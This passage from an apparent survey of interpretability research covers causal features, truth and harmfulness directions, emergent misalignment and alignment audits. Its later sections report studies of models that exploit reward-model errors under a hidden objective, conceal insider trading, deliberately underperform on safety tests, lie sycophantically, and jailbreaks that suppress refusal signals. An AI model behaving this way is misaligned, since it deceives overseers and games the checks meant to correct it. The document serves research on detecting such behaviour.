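The patching test has the opposite limitation. It shows which heads can restore an answer on a damaged prompt, but not whether the model would lose the answer on an intact prompt if the invariant heads were removed. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the invariant heads may detect the task, which the causal heads then carry out, or may be a backup that ordinary prompts don't need. In either case, someone who assumed that the invariant heads produce the answers would be wrong, even though the model represents the concept and often answers correctly.

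### Predicting mistakes from causal features

If causal features drive a model's answers, they may also reveal when an answer is wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks:

- output the name that occurs only once in a short story about two people
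- decide whether a price lies between two bounds
- name the country that a city is in
- answer multiple-choice exam questions
- follow an instruction to reveal nothing about the Harry Potter books

For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect how the task is solved, such as adding typos, replacing the dollar sign with a pound sign, or using Chinese names. These changes lowered the model's accuracy, in one case from 98 to 71 per cent. They aimed to predict which answers were right.

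Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research had found in the model. In the name task, the key variable is whether the unrepeated name comes first or second. The method has three steps:

1. Use distributed alignment search to find the subspace that carries this variable on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. For a new prompt, copy the contents of that subspace into runs on several of these familiar prompts.
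3. Check whether the familiar runs now give the answers that the variable should produce. If the new prompt's answer implies "second", for instance, each familiar run should output its second name. The more reliably this happens, the more likely the new answer is to be correct.

The other method, value probing, needs fewer runs. It fits a probe inside the same subspace to read the variable's value, and uses the probe's confidence to predict whether the model's answer is correct. For example, a probability of 0.98 for "first" predicts a correct answer, while 0.55 gives little confidence in the answer.

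Huang and colleagues compared these with the model's own output probabilities and with probes trained directly to recognize correct answers. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, which is how often it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods and came first in eight of the ten changed settings. The table gives one setting for each task:

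| Change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| New currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Different example cities | 0.931 | 0.652 | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| Distracting extra option | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.772 | 0.649 | 0.648 | 0.739 |

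Many features predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did after the prompts changed. On the price task, the last-token probe scored 0.955 with the original prompts, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but it fell to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed.

Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong. Predicting correctness from causal features also requires a good account of the model's algorithm in advance. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, and on familiar questions the method was slightly worse at predicting correctness than the model's own output probabilities.

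### A forecast for one input and a guarantee for all of them

Counterfactual simulation can succeed where a guarantee is impossible, as in the matching-token network. The network's match feature m is always correct, but on new vocabularies its gate s blocks m and the network answers "no". On "dax wug dax", m = 1. If we copy this value into a run on animal names, where the gate is open, the output is "yes". The network's answer to "dax wug dax" was "no", so the two disagree and the method correctly predicts a mistake. On "dax wug fep", m = 0 and both answers are "no", so the method correctly predicts success. Value probing would miss the mistake because it measures only m, which is clear on every string.

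Counterfactual simulation thus gives the right verdict on every string in this example, although the network gets every new match wrong. However, the method needs the network's answer to a string to reach a verdict, so it can't assess strings that nobody has run, whereas a certificate covers every string in the domain. It can also be wrong about a string that someone has run. If m were 1 for a string that doesn't match and the network answered "yes", the method would pass the error because the feature and the answer would agree.

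A method with a high AUC-ROC can also be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Huang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a method flags 80 per cent of incorrect answers and 20 per cent of correct ones. In a balanced test, 80 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong. But if the model is right 96 per cent of the time, 1,000 answers include 40 incorrect ones, of which the method flags 32, and 960 correct ones, of which it flags 192. Only 14 per cent of the flagged answers are then wrong. The method may still be useful where someone can easily check the flagged answers.

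Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors often worked badly in a new format, while Huang and colleagues found that causal features were the most reliable predictors after a change. Both findings can be true. Huang and colleagues compared causal features with other features, and did not select any for invariance. Their method also doesn't require the causal feature to work in every setting. If the feature stops working whenever the model makes a mistake, it is a good predictor of whether the model is right.

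The two results could conflict if a model succeeds in a new format by using a different internal code. Counterfactual simulation fitted to the old code might then predict that correct answers are wrong. The function vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that this can happen. Huang and colleagues did not test such a switch in format. Their exam questions, for example, were multiple choice both before and after the change. Running their method across the formats that Opiełka and colleagues used would test this directly.

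### Changing one feature without changing others

An intervention on a feature is hard to interpret if it also alters something else. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how often this happens. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone.

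Suppose a method identifies a candidate continent feature. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the feature's value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The researcher then makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute correctly, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The final score is the average of the two.

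In Llama2-7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search trained to leave other attributes alone. It scored 60.1 per cent on new entities and 65.6 per cent on new prompts. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50 per cent, because it would leave the other attributes undisturbed but never change the intended one. Sparse autoencoders scored slightly below that level, at 48.6 and 46.8 per cent. When distributed alignment search lacked the extra training, swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time.

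None of the five supervised methods fully separated country from language, or latitude from longitude. The model may work out a city's language from its country, in which case changing the country should change the language too, even with a perfect method. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, so that explanation doesn't fit them. The benchmark covered activations at only one token, and the model may store attributes across several, so better separation may be possible.

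The same difficulty applies to features thought to represent rules. If swapping an "antonym" feature also changes the language of the answer, the swap does not show what the feature's antonym part does alone.

### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search belongs to a wider approach called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if one can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the activations mapped to it. Distributed alignment search uses only linear maps, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

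Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, the definition is almost empty. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs, as with finite strings of text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output.
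- The network is large enough to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Since no layer loses information, the activations in each run identify its input. An unrestricted map can therefore implement the algorithm itself, like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs that produced the swapped activations, looks up the answer the algorithm would give, and selects activations that make the network produce that answer.

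In practice, maps can learn to do this even for networks that can't perform the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the name task. With a small neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights. With linear maps, accuracy followed the largest model's performance on the task much more closely during training, and was nearly perfect only once training was complete.

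The flexible map did badly when the names in the test differed from those used to fit it. Testing on new names is the same precaution that researchers take when they fit a probe on one vocabulary and test it on another. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization to new inputs should be central to judging such maps. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to think that the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. But they have no principled way to choose the balance, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

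The studies by Opiełka and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues used whole heads or linear subspaces, so the theorem does not directly undermine them. But this restriction means they might miss a feature that the model stores in a nonlinear form. For instance, cosine similarity could fail to detect a shared antonym feature.

### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels:

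1. **Association:** does the feature go together with the behaviour?
2. **Intervention:** does changing the feature change the behaviour, on average, over the tested inputs?
3. **Counterfactual:** on this particular input, would the behaviour have been different if the feature had been different?

Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Probes and the invariance scores of Opiełka and colleagues provide evidence at the first level, and patching and steering provide it at the second. Joshi and colleagues add that patching usually shows only that a component is sufficient to change an answer. That component may be neither necessary nor unique, because other components may also be sufficient. Likewise, steering shows that a direction can control behaviour, but not that the model uses this direction to represent the concept.

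The third level is easier to reach for networks than for patients in a medical trial, who cannot both take a drug and not take it. A researcher can rerun a deterministic network on the same input with one activation changed. Translating the result into concepts is the hard part. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognized the request as harmful, the researcher has to know which activations amount to that recognition.

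Even a counterfactual result covers only the input it was obtained on. Extending it to other inputs requires assumptions about what stays the same between them. In causal inference, the theory of transportability describes when such an extension is valid. Joshi and colleagues propose using it to predict which prompts an edit will work on, but this is still a research question and no method is available yet.

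Barbiero and colleagues (2026) propose defining interpretability in terms of symmetries, meaning changes that should leave an explanation the same. Joshi and colleagues object that researchers who look only for structure with symmetries that seem natural to humans may overlook other structure that affects behaviour. Function vectors illustrate this concern, since they change with the format but still drive the answers.

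### Testing a known circuit under new wording

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested whether causal effects carry over to new prompts. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, again had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a key to". Researchers already knew much of the mechanism, because Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) had identified the attention heads that move the right name into the answer.

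Patching confirmed their account. A single head, L9H9 (in the tenth of the model's twelve layers, which are numbered from zero), was enough to close the whole gap between runs with different names. Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder and picked out features that respond when a particular name is the right answer. Removing one reduced the model's preference for that name, but removing fifteen together still left 98 per cent of answers correct. The features therefore contribute to the model's answers, but the model can also reach those answers in other ways.

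Next, Munigety replaced the places and objects with new ones and, separately, rewrote the sentence as "After Mary and Tom arrived at the beach, it was Tom who handed a key to". The features' effect is measured in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities:

| Measurement | Original prompts | New places and objects | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed by patching L9H9 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
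| Average effect of removing a name feature | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| AUC-ROC of the features as detectors of the right name | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the new sentence structure, the features still detected the right name perfectly, but removing them had less than half the original effect. For the "Sid" feature, the effect fell by nine tenths. A feature's value can therefore be invariant under a change of wording even though the model's reliance on it changes. In the parenthesis models, a head could predict a rule without helping to apply it. Here, the same feature contributed to the answer in both settings, but by different amounts.

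The more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the common practice of treating the most selective features as the most important.

When Munigety used eight names that were missing from the autoencoder's training data, the model still answered every prompt correctly, but none of the ten features was the strongest for any of those names. Three other features responded instead. The original search had passed over them because they were not selective for any one training name.

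## Features for truth, harm and other values

For most of the rules discussed so far, a formula gives the right answer, such as the product of two permutations or whether the parentheses in a string are correctly nested. Nobody has such a formula for honesty or avoiding harm. A certificate requires the right answer for every input in its domain, but for a value, people know the answer only in the cases they have judged, and they disagree about some of those.

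Invariance is also harder to define for values, because deciding which changes should make no difference is a moral judgement. For example, it should not matter whether a fraudster is named Maria or David, but it often matters what the person intended or whether the other party consented.

### Choosing what a value should ignore

The blog post *Alignment from equivariance II* proposes writing moral principles as symmetry conditions like those used for images. Some principles call for invariance and others for equivariance. Suppose Maria has forged invoices and a colleague asks a model about it. Let x be the colleague's question, and let g replace Maria's name with David's. The verdict v, that the forgery was wrong, should be invariant, so v(g·x) = v(x). The advice a, "report Maria", should be equivariant, so a(g·x) = g·a(x), which is "report David". If the advice were invariant, the model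 would tell the colleague to report Maria even when David had forged the invoices.

The post also suggests asking a model in English whether one should do X, having it translate the question into German, and asking again. If it answers "ja" whenever it answered "yes" across a set of questions, the answers depend on something beyond the wording. But a model that approves of fraud in both languages would pass, so the test measures consistency, not whether the model has the right values. The post leaves it to the people in charge to decide which differences count as details.

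Even swapping names can change the relevant facts. If Paolo Rossi awards a contract to Maria Rossi, their shared surname is a reason to suspect a conflict of interest, and changing only one surname removes it. Consistent renaming, such as changing both surnames to Bianchi, preserves that reason, as in the matching-token rule. But it fails when a name is evidence of something else, such as why an attacker chose a victim.

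### A feature that ignores consent

A feature that is invariant to too many differences can be as bad as one that is invariant to too few. Suppose a researcher wants a feature for theft and fits a probe on stories in which a thief empties someone else's account and stories in which a customer pays for shopping from her own. The probe finds a feature m that is 1 when a person takes money from another person's account and 0 otherwise. This feature classifies every story correctly and does not change with names, currencies, amounts or languages.

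Now take four new stories in which Ana moves money out of Ben's account:

| Did Ben agree? | Did Ana believe the money was hers? | m | Is it theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 | no |
| yes | yes | 1 | no |
| no | yes | 1 | no |
| no | no | 1 | yes |

The feature is correct for one story in four. Testing its invariance would not reveal the problem, because it passes all the invariance tests that a good feature would, plus some that a good feature should fail. If the group of transformations includes one that adds or removes Ben's consent, a theft and a permitted transfer lie in the same orbit, and an invariant feature must be wrong for one of them. The kernel machines of Tomàs and colleagues failed because their features were invariant under too few of the rule's symmetries, whereas this feature is invariant under a transformation that is not a symmetry of the rule.

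### Representing, recognizing and weighing

A model can have a value in at least three senses. It can represent the value, so that texts about honesty produce different activations from texts about courage. It can recognize when the value applies, for instance by identifying that a flattering reference letter would be a lie. And it can give the value weight when it conflicts with something else the model is disposed to do.

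Finding that a model recognizes lies reveals little about how much weight it gives to avoiding them. For example, let h = 1 if an answer would be a lie, let k = 1 if the truth would hurt someone, and suppose a model tells the truth when ah − bk is positive. When the truth would hurt someone, a model with a = 2 and b = 1 tells it, since 2 − 1 = 1, while a model with a = 1 and b = 2 lies, since 1 − 2 = −1. A probe for h reads it perfectly in both models. Tests where the truth hurts nobody can't distinguish the models either, because k = 0 and both are honest.

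### Is there one direction for truth?

Truth is the best-studied case because people mostly agree on which statements to label true. Representing truth is only part of honesty, because a model can represent a statement as false and still output it.

Early probes for truth had an embarrassing weakness. Fitted on statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", they failed on negated ones such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions instead of one. In simplified form, let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then

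τg + τpq,

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. If g and q are perpendicular, a probe fitted on affirmative statements points along g + q, and it gives a negated statement the score

τ(g + q)·(g − q) = τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²).

The probe classifies negated statements correctly if g is longer than q, but if q is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true. Bürger and colleagues isolated g by fitting on both affirmative and negated statements. According to a summary of the paper, their classifier was right on 94 per cent of simple statements and on 95 per cent of 52 more realistic cases of lying, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression on the realistic cases. When asked whether g was an elementary feature or a mixture of features that might not occur together on new inputs, the summary's author said they could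 not rule out a mixture.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, q accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation and g for about 0.1. The formula predicts that a probe fitted on affirmative statements will reverse on negated ones at that layer. The probe did reverse between layers 4 and 10, with an AUC-ROC near 0 on negated statements. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two shares are equal. In deeper layers g has the larger share, and the probe transfers well. A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore have concluded that the truth feature was general, half general, or tracking something else.

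Poulis and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the statements and found that truth directions were reliable for recalled facts but much less reliable for statements that required counting items in a list or doing several steps of arithmetic. Telling the model to judge correctness changed the directions.

### Near-perpendicular directions across tasks

A related property is whether the model's own answer is correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested three models, fitting a probe for this property on each of seven question sets that covered trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The probes transferred between similar sets of trivia questions but mostly failed to transfer between other sets. When the researchers forced each probe to use few activations, probes for different tasks used almost entirely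 different ones. A probe fitted on six tasks together still performed poorly on the seventh, as did the best weighted sum of the six separate probes.

The failures of transfer are clear, but "nearly orthogonal" is too strong a description of the geometry. Azizian and colleagues apply it to any cosine below 0.5, although 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional layer they studied typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines between three tasks, none above 0.31 in any of five models, but even these are compatible with a shared component.

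Cosines can also mislead because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of those activations, the similarity of probes w_A and w_B is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

Two probes with weights w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to be near opposites. But if the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes rank most inputs similarly. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

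Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes fitted on any one of these transferred well to the others. But they did little better than chance, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe fitted on all the domains together did well on all of them. A single direction can therefore separate true from false in every domain tested, but the probe had seen labelled examples from each one. Azizian and colleagues' experiment with a missing task is a closer test of whether a probe works on untested inputs, and its result was negative.

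The transfer to ethics is remarkable because the ethics labels record whether behaviour is acceptable. "I told the jury the correct information" counts as an ethical "truth" even if the speaker did no such thing. A direction that separates both facts from falsehoods and good conduct from bad may therefore track something broader than truth, such as what most people would approve of or expect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that these directions track truth. In a one-layer transformer, a truth direction emerged from statistics alone, where "true" meant only that an attribute occurred frequently with its subject. If large models learn truth in the same way, the direction could classify popular misconceptions as true.

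### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Goodman's problem arises whenever two labels agree on all the fitting data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an exact example, a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials might have learned to read either. The two always differ with rivals, so a probe that scores *a* at detecting the true bit must score 1 − *a* at detecting the prescribed answer.

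Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it gave every rival a false answer. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 as a truth detector on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still contained information about the truth, and the first probe scored low because ally trials alone did not determine what it measured. The second probe had twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, and it may have read a stored copy of the prompt. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can be perfectly accurate on honest answers without tracking truth.

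A direction can detect truth even if the model does not use it to answer. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how strongly it favoured the right answer over a wrong one. Steering with domain-specific directions slightly increased this preference on average (+0.05 in log-probability), while steering with the general direction slightly reduced it (−0.07). Similarly, Opiełka and colleagues found that the most invariant attention heads were not the ones driving the answers. However, the steering test favours directions learned from facts, and the general direction had also been fitted on sycophantic answers.

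### Harmfulness and refusal

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, which links a judgement (this is harmful) to an action (decline). Researchers had found a refusal direction that makes a model refuse when added to the activations and comply when removed, and some took it to represent harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at both the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn.

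Activations for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones form two clusters, both at the end of the request and at the end of the prompt. The model's mistakes help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. When the model accepts a harmful request, the activations lie near those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but near those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. When it refuses a harmless request, they lie near those for harmless requests at the first position and refused requests at the second. The activations therefore encode harmfulness at the first position and the coming refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1.

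Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test to tell the two apart. They asked the model, "User wants to make a cake. Could this user prompt cause harm?" and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

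The first result is convincing, since a direction that merely triggered refusals would not produce "Certainly". The second is weaker because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word that could begin a refusal, so a push towards refusal words could hide a change in the model's judgement. For a request to make a bomb, the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No", which is not a more cautious judgement. In a discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" is not declining to answer, and the authors agreed that the direction may act on refusal words and not on a general concept of declining.

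Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, exploit this separation by suppressing the refusal signal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. The matching-token network fails in the same way, because it has a correct feature that its readout does not use. An outside monitor can still use the harmfulness feature. On harmful requests phrased as persuasion, a classifier built on Qwen2's harmfulness clusters was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

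Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions are fairly consistent across kinds of harm, while harmfulness directions vary by risk category. Someone looking for the most content-invariant safety feature would therefore pick refusal, even though it is closer to the output than harmfulness is and further from the reason for refusing. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions as a weakness and proposes training that couples them.

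### Why harm detectors failed on new requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes to distinguish malicious from ordinary requests in seven models. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out requests from the same datasets, but fell to between 0 and 43 per cent on malicious requests from two other datasets. In Llama-3.1-70B, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 0.4 per cent.

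They then tried to find out what the probes had learned:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually above 95 per cent.
- **Harmless rewrites.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request and kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes called 63 to 92 per cent of the rewrites malicious.
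- **Rewording the rewrites.** When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of these harmless requests, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly.
- **Alarming words.** On innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process, the false-alarm rate was 40 to 80 per cent.

The bomb and bread requests are a real counterpart to the Ana and Ben example. The probe's output stayed the same when the harmfulness of the request changed, but shifted when only the wording did. Every probe had been fitted on malicious requests from one source and ordinary requests from another, so phrasing was enough to separate them.

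This does not show that the models fail to recognize harm. Each new dataset contained only one class, so an accuracy near zero means that the probe classified nearly every request as harmless. A shifted threshold could cause that even if the probe still scored malicious requests higher than ordinary ones. The main experiments also used activations from the last token of the prompt at the last layer. If formatting followed the request, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this was a poor place to look for harmfulness.

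### A direction for misalignment

The best evidence that one direction can control a model's behavior across topics comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a direction as the average difference in activations between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. According to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. Cosine similarities between directions from models trained on different bad advice were mostly above 0.8.

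Wang, Dupré la Tour and their colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar result in GPT-4o with a different method, a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the thousand features whose strength rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice and steered the model with each. The most effective feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in models fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law or cars. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports features with similar effects in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

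These interventions have large effects across many topics, which is much more than the truth directions offer. But they may act on a style or a character more than on a value. The toxic-persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire does cause factual errors. Different features therefore control different behaviours that are all called "misalignment".

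How far a direction reaches also depends on the form of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets, some of which they rewrote as code without changing the content:

| Datasets compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
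| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

A shared chat format brought the fine-tuning directions closer together than shared content did. The direction from bad medical advice was closer to the direction from a harmless fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, both in chat format, than to the direction from the same medical advice in code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

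Li and colleagues could also predict where misalignment would spread. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each test prompt lay from the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful replies to prompts that were closer to this average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. On this account, the fine-tuned models generalized by similarity, as Montero and colleagues' image models did, and the convergent direction reflects how alike the first datasets were.

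Other results are mixed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training topic, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient, which may explain why a general direction forms. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and added it to a copy that had become misaligned through training on risky financial advice. That training had lowered the honesty score from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adding the direction raised it above 56.3 per cent, so the direction still worked after the model's behaviour had changed.

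*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that its directions suppressed misalignment strongly but induced it only weakly, and concluded that they probably mark the effect of fine-tuning rather than a general concept. In the artificial tasks of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread to every subject, reaching 84 to 93 per cent of answers, but hardly at all to one task with a different structure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced an apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely to the length of the training answers. These directions therefore seem to work well across changes of subject but often fail when the format changes.

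### From recognizing a value to weighing it

Research on values in general has mostly studied how models represent them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate linear directions for the categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits a probe for each of six such categories by contrasting moral sentences with matched neutral ones. Such a probe can succeed by detecting that a sentence concerns care or harm, without distinguishing kindness from cruelty.

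In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing all three senses of having a value. They fitted probes for ten values, including equality, integrity and curiosity, on abstract descriptions of each value. They then applied the probes to stories in which people act on the value and to written reasoning about a decision. In all six models, each probe responded more to texts about its own value than to texts about the others. A curiosity probe might respond to a story about children deciphering an old diary, even if the story never uses the word "curiosity". This is evidence of recognition, although a probe could be picking up vocabulary that is common in stories about curious people, such as "diary" or "attic".

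Steering along the same directions changed how relevant the models judged a value to be to a story and which of two actions they chose, but not their judgements about abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values are stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that modest steering rarely overturns a confident answer. Zhang and colleagues had removed stories and decisions on which the model was already nearly certain, but the abstract descriptions remained sharply divided into relevant and irrelevant.

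Changing a model's choice by steering also doesn't measure how much weight the model ordinarily gives a value. In the earlier calculation, if steering raises h from 1 to 3, the total for the model with a = 1 and b = 2 becomes 3 − 2 = 1, so it tells the truth. The model's weights have not changed, and it would still lie without steering.

| Work | What it tested | Evidence about weight |
|---|---|---|
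| Azizian and colleagues; Poulis and colleagues; Jayabahu | Whether activations reveal that an answer, a statement or a bit is true | None |
| Ying and colleagues | Recognizing truth and several kinds of lying; steering on factual questions | Little: the questions set honesty against no other aim |
| Zhao and colleagues | Recognizing harm, separately from refusing | Indirect: a model can recognize harm and still comply |
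| *False Sense of Security* | Whether probes recognize malicious requests | None |
| *Persona Features*; Vetter and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Which directions change conduct, and on which prompts | Little: they change behaviour without isolating a value |
| *BACH-V* | Representing and recognizing ten values; steering choices | Some: choices between two actions, but only under steering |

*Steering Geometry* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to testing trade-offs between values. It steers a model towards one value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and measures the effect on the others. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The design would show whether strengthening one value weakens another, though only under artificial steering.

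A researcher could measure weight directly by strengthening the reasons to lie step by step and recording where an unsteered model begins to lie. In the calculation, k grows from 0 until ah − bk changes sign, at k = a/b. Repeating the experiment on new topics would test whether a/b is invariant. But someone would first have to decide across which topics it should be, since a model might reasonably trade truth for kindness at one point when the subject is a friend's haircut and at a very different point when it is a medical diagnosis.

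## How alignment audits use internal features and how these can mislead

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has goals, values or behaviours that its developer does not want. Auditors question the model, search its training data, put it in staged situations and, if they have access, examine its activations. They have to reach a verdict on a particular model, often just before its release, and they can't safely stage the situations that would matter most.

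### A planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods on a model with a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models give high scores to answers with certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training then rewarded it for producing some of these quirks. The model also produced others that training had never rewarded, so it had learned something more general than the rewarded quirks.

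Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse-autoencoder features, searches of the training data and behavioural tests. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective. Internal features helped, but it is hard to tell how much, because the three successful teams could also search training data that contained the invented documents. Auditors of a new model may have no such documents, and they don't know whether there is an objective to look for.

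### Deception probes

An auditor can also look for one known kind of misconduct by fitting a probe for it and running the probe on everything the model writes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They fitted probes in Llama-3.3-70B on simple material, such as answers written under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

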